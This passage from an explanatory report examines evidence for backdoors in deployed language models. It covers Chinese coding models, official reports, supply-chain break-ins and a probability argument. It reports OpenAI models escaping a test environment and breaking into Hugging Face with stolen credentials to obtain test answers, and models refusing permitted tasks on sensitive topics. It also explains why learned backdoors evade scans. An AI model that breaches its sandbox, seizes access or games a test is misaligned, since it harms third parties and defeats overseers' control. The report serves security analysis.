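Later tests found similar effects in newer models. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, compared four Chinese models with one American model. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model showed no such change. Because the comparison included only one American model, it can't separate the effect of national origin from other differences between the models. The higher counts could also have an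 innocent cause, such as longer programs for government users.

The Chinese models also refused many tasks on subjects Beijing considers off limits. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. These refusals resemble a backdoor because they depend on the topic and are probably deliberate. But they aren't hidden, since the user sees the refusal and the legal requirement behind it is public.

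### What official bodies have said

NIST's taxonomy of attacks shows that backdoors are possible and worth preparing for, but it does not establish that anyone has planted one in a deployed model. It describes real campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, but these involved no trigger.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The committees had spent seven months on it and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and programming.

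The report's main finding on security is that the risks are growing, and that the models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding does not assert that any particular model has a backdoor. Some of the report's more specific warnings concern the misuse of capable models rather than hidden triggers. For example, it says that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu can write complete cyberattacks, and that an attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks.

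The committees also drew on classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so officials may know of evidence that the public can't assess. On the public record, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says that solid evidence has never confirmed the fear that Chinese models contain hidden security backdoors.

Critics of a ban argue for milder measures. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that users can train censorship out of a model after its release, and that sellers can label products built on Chinese models. Retraining may work for censorship, because anyone can find it by asking about forbidden subjects, then ask again to check whether it is gone. Retraining is less reliable against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because users don't know which input to test.

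### Break-ins that could have given an attacker access

Attackers have repeatedly gained, or nearly gained, the kind of access they would need to plant a backdoor. In December 2022, they hijacked a package used by test builds of PyTorch, a popular library for training models. Someone who can run code on a developer's machine could also tamper with a training run, for example by altering the code that computes the loss.

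Model hubs have had similar weaknesses. Hugging Face runs a program that converts models to a safer file format and offers the converted versions to the models' owners. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate this program and replace users' models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. This was also a demonstration, but it revealed a way to reach many genuine accounts at once.

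In the most serious known break-in, in July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems and accessed internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or data sets, and the company verified that its own software packages were clean.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been a group of its own AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that the models had found exposed user credentials with write access to the hub and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers.

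The models were looking for test answers, and nothing published about the incident suggests that they altered a checkpoint. But someone with write access to an account can replace its models while keeping their real names, which would deceive far more people than uploading a model under a misspelled name. The incident is good evidence that such access can be obtained, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor.

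An attacker may not need to break in. Zeng and colleagues note that people who run AI agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model instead of the original release. Anyone who handled that copy could have changed it.

### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

A count of zero means little unless someone would probably have noticed a backdoor. If there are n backdoored models in use, and each has an independent chance c of being found, confirmed and made public, then:

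probability of no confirmed case = (1 − c)ⁿ

If the chance c that a backdoored model becomes a confirmed case were 50%, five backdoored models would produce no confirmed cases only 3% of the time, so a count of zero would be reassuring. If c is 1%, a hundred backdoored models would produce none 37% of the time, and a count of zero would be surprising only if there were about 300. Nobody has measured c, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

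The scans that cover millions of models check for malicious code but not for backdoors learned in the weights. Detectors for learned backdoors exist, but they raise too many false alarms to be used on a whole hub. Ordinary use is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, especially if the attacker uses the trigger on only a few victims.

A victim may also mistake the attack for an ordinary fault. Language models often write insecure code and make false claims even without a backdoor, so a planted flaw in a program looks like many others. Even a victim who suspects the model may not be able to trace its origin. The House committees point out that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its source.

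To confirm a backdoor, an investigator has to find the trigger, show that it reliably produces the target behaviour, and establish that someone planted it on purpose. The DeepSeek investigation stalled at the last step, even though the weights are public and CrowdStrike had collected 30,250 answers. It might never have begun if the trigger had been less conspicuous than a politically sensitive word.

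Still, real backdoors may simply be rare. Criminals have easier options. The fake OpenAI release, for example, let them steal information without altering a model's behaviour. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the victim installs the model, gives it access to something valuable and the trigger then appears. Until recently, planting one in a large language model without damaging the model also took specialist skill. AI agents can now do some of this work cheaply, so the lack of past cases is a poor guide to how often attackers will try to plant backdoors in future.
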